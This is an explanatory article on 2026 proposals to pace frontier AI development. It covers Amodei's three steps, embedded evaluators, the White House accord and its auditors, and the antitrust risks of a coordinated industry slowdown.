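*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps to give safety work time to catch up with AI capabilities. Companies would first admit independent evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that this "pacing" doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

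Anthropic committed to the first step alone. This step gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the AI model tester METR, "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. The evaluators check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea great and promised that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

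Embedded evaluators can reveal a company's capabilities but don't limit them. They could see better algorithms and small experiments that an inspector counting chips would miss. But, as Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Suppose one company promises three months of safety testing before each release and another promises three weeks. Evaluators could truthfully report that both kept their word, even as the second pulled ahead.

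The second step would set actual limits. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint at which a model with a certain hacking ability must pass specified safety tests before its developer can continue. Companies might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. A signatory could still gain a lead over another. If two companies reached the checkpoint on the same day and one passed in two months while the other needed six, the first would be four months ahead.

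Some people might welcome that gain, because it would reward good safety research. Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. But the incentive works only if companies can't easily pass the tests without being safe. If companies chose their own testers, a company could gain just as much by finding a lenient one.

Amodei also claimed that coordinated pacing would give developers time without losing them commercial advantage. That could be true for the leaders if every company slowed equally, but an equal slowdown would also preserve their lead. Companies further behind would have reason to object, much as Beijing would to a freeze on chip stocks.

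The White House took a looser approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of each company's board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

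On 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

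None of these duties limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it. The auditors are another weakness. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the AI audit firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the concern is reasonable because the companies will hire their own auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, but even a binding accord would not prevent a signatory from pulling ahead.

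Amodei went further in his November essay and proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks before they trained a frontier model or used it internally. Regulators could block training or release if the risks were unacceptable. The law would also limit how far AI could take over improving AI. As a first step, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. If it trained a new model every four months, the wait would cover about a ninth of each cycle.

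| Measure | Effect on capability | Who checks | How a company could comply and still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Reveals it to the evaluators | Independent organisations | By any means its own commitments allow |
| Coordinated limits | Would slow its growth | Probably evaluators, with government support | By passing safety tests sooner, or through whatever has no limit |
| White House accord | No limit | Company teams, hired auditors and board committees | By almost any means |
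| Amodei's proposed law | Could block or delay some models | Regulators and licensed testers | By passing safety tests sooner, or through whatever has no limit |

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Companies might not be allowed to agree on the limits in the second row. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors simply to restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as one of these. The firm thinks companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set their own timetable.

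Companies that set their own timetables can still pull ahead of each other. The terms that would best prevent this also carry the most legal risk. For example, a court might see a fixed ratio of compute between two companies as competitors dividing up a market, which is automatically illegal. States can sign such a deal because competition law doesn't govern treaties on their own armed forces.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies didn't need one to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The two statements are compatible if companies may share safety information but not agree on how fast to develop models. Similarly, a 2014 US policy statement on cybersecurity supports sharing technical information about threats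 but doesn't necessarily cover coordination on pace or release dates, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains.

Lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and that the law already protects them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown instead of shared safety procedures that would slow them down as a side effect. Both views appear in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

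Clubic also describes a European case of the opposite danger. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies that agreed on a minimum safety standard could similarly be tempted to treat it as a maximum, so that none of them lost ground by being more careful.

Critics suspect the leading companies want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Self-interest is a good reason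 to have someone other than the market leaders set the pace, though it doesn't make the safety concern false.

In late autumn 2026, it was still unclear how antitrust law would treat a joint slowdown by AI companies. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and its acting antitrust chief had offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. A lawsuit already accused leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown would need special protection.

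Congress could avoid most of this difficulty by setting the limits itself, because companies would then not need to agree on them. But the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation on AI. An American law also wouldn't stop laboratories in China from developing more capable models, so the problem between the two countries would remain.
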